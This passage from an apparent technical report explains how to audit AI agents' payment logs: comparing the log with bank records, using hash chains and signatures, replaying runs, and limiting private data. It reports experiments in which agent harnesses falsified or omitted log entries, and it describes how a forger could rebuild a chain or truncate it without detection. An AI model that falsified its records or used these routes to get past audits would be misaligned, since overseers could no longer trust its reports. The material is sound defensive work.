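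Gemini caught the most alterations only because it was suspicious of so many records.

Comparing the record with a second one worked far better. The sandbox around the harness kept its own record of the messages to and from the model and the processes that the harness started. A program then looked for items that appeared in only one of the two records. On runs with GPT-5.5, the program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had fixed all its rules before those runs, so they could not have tuned the rules to the results.

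### Checking the log against the bank

For payments, a second record already exists, because the bank keeps its own list. If the harness sends a reference such as `run-12/35` with each payment, the company can compare the two line by line:

| Where the payment appears | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Only in the bank's list | the harness repeated the payment or left it out of the log, or someone else made it |
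| Only in the log | the entry is false, or the bank has not processed the payment yet |

The comparison has to count rows as well as match references, since a duplicate payment may carry the same reference as the original.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that an auditor cannot do without a record of this kind. Suppose the company claims that a manager approved every payment, and the auditor reads only records that the harness controls. Two histories fit the same log:

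```
History 1:  payments a and b, both approved
History 2:  payments a and b, both approved, and payment c, not approved
The log:    a and b
```

In the second history, the harness left out `c`. The auditor reads the same log in both cases and must reach the same verdict, so confirming the claim would be an error in the second. No rule based on that log alone can safely confirm the claim.

Disproving the claim takes much less evidence, only one payment that the agent certainly made and a complete list of approvals that does not include it. If the company has lost part of the list, a missing approval proves nothing, and Zhao would have the auditor call the claim undecidable and name the missing record. The list should come from a service that the agent does not control. A confirmation logged by the agent's own chat window shows only that someone or something clicked a button under the manager's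 account. A signature from the manager's phone is stronger evidence.

If the bank lists a payment that the log doesn't, the agent may not have made it. In Zhao's teaching example, a signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The company can distinguish the agent's payments from a person's by giving the agent its own login at the bank.

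The EU AI Act requires less than this. In the European Commission's online edition, *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events, and *Article 14* requires that people overseeing these systems can monitor, override and stop them. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

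### Protecting the log from later changes

The bank has no record of refused payments or of the manager's answers, so the company depends on its own logs for these. It can start with append-only storage, which lets programs add entries but not change or delete them. An administrator may still be able to replace the whole file, and a hash chain helps detect that.

In a hash chain, each entry has a digest that depends on the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation service for agents, computes it from the previous digest, the entry's number and the entry's contents. Here is a chain for a refused payment, where `H` is the function that computes digests:

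```
d0 = a fixed starting value
d1 = H(d0, 1, "requested: approval of INV-317, 4200 dollars")
d2 = H(d1, 2, "answer: no")
d3 = H(d2, 3, "run ended without payment")
```

Suppose a forger changes the second entry to "answer: yes". A checking program recomputes the entry's digest, gets a value other than `d2`, and reports the second entry. If the forger also replaces `d2`, the third entry no longer matches, because `d3` depends on the old `d2`. But if the forger replaces `d3` too, the chain is consistent again, and only someone with a copy of the original `d3` could detect the change.

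Cutting entries off the end is even easier, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. To detect this, the checking program in *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs made by agents, can compare the log with an entry count and latest digest stored elsewhere.

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), each digest also depends on a secret key, so someone who can edit the file but lacks the key cannot compute valid replacements. In tests, the checking program detected all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs, 100 for each of five methods. None of the methods involved removing entries from the end, which a key does not prevent.

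The key has to stay out of reach of the agent's process, such as in a separate logging service, or model-written code could read it and forge entries. With a shared key, anyone who can check the log can also forge it, so an outside auditor has to trust everyone at the company who has the key. Digital signatures avoid this because the service signs with a private key and the auditor checks with a public one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a draft internet standard for agents' logs that combines a hash chain with optional signatures. The company could still rewrite the log and sign it again, so it should regularly send the latest digest to someone outside the company.

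*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), which keeps a chained log. ARM is a proxy that runs in a separate process from the model and checks every tool call before passing it on. It logs refused calls as well as allowed ones, with the tool's name, the arguments, the decision, the reason and the result of each check. Each entry contains the digest of the previous entry.

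ARM's log records decisions, so an "allow" entry for a payment means that ARM passed the call on, but the bank may still have rejected it. The chain uses no key, so someone with full write access could rebuild it. They could also change the last entry without rebuilding anything, because no later entry contains its digest yet.

A hash chain cannot correct an entry that was false when the harness wrote it, or supply one that the harness never wrote. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28. A chain protects entries only once they are written, so the comparison with the bank's list tests whether the log was true and complete to begin with.

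### Replaying a run for review

An auditor may want to follow a run step by step to find out why it took a particular branch. Replay, the method that resumes a paused run, also works for this, with a handler that only supplies logged answers:

```
any operation op(args), k ->
    n = n + 1
    if log[n] is missing or is not for op(args): stop and report
    k(log[n].answer)
```

Here each `log[n]` combines an operation's request with its outcome. The handler stops at the end of the log and never performs an operation, so the auditor can run the program on a computer with no connection to the bank.

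The log must also include the model's replies. In scripted tests of ETAS's coding agent, handlers supplied both the model's replies and the tools' results, so the agent's controller needed only the console and ran with its decision logic unchanged.

An auditor needs the model's recorded reply because asking the model again may not reproduce it. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and the provider may have changed or withdrawn the model since the run. If the model matched an invoice to Northfield Services in March and matches it to Northfield Supplies in October, the October reply does not explain the March payment. Repeating the question many times can still help estimate how often the model makes that mistake. The log should also identify the versions of the model, the tool definitions and the approval rule, because an auditor who replays a run under a newer rule might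 wrongly conclude that the harness violated the rule.

A replay can expose some faults in the log. If an entry is missing from the middle, the program requests an operation that does not match the next entry, and the handler stops. A replay does not detect a false receipt, because the program accepts whatever answer it gets. The log also omits anything a shell script did on its own, unless a monitor in the operating system recorded it.

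### Snapshots and private data

A snapshot from the moment of approval lets the auditor see the program's variables as they were while the manager was deciding, without rerunning the earlier steps. But it lacks any values the program had already discarded from memory. It also depends on its interpreter, whereas a text log stays readable for years.

Snapshots also intrude on privacy because they include data unrelated to the manager's decision. Replay logs can too, since the model's replies and the tools' results may include whole emails or customer files. Zhao recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed to settle the claim, with limits on who can read them and for how long.

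The service in *aiAuthZ* can erase private data without breaking its hash chain. The chain covers the decisions and a digest of each item's contents, while the encrypted contents are stored in separate columns. After the retention period, the service clears those columns and logs the erasure. An auditor can still verify that a decision was made and what it was, but can no longer replay the run. If a digest covers only a supplier's name and an amount, someone could recover them by computing digests for likely combinations until one matches, unless the digest also depends on a secret value.

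A company could delete the snapshots once it has matched a run's payments with the bank's list, and keep the much smaller log of requests, decisions and outcomes for longer.
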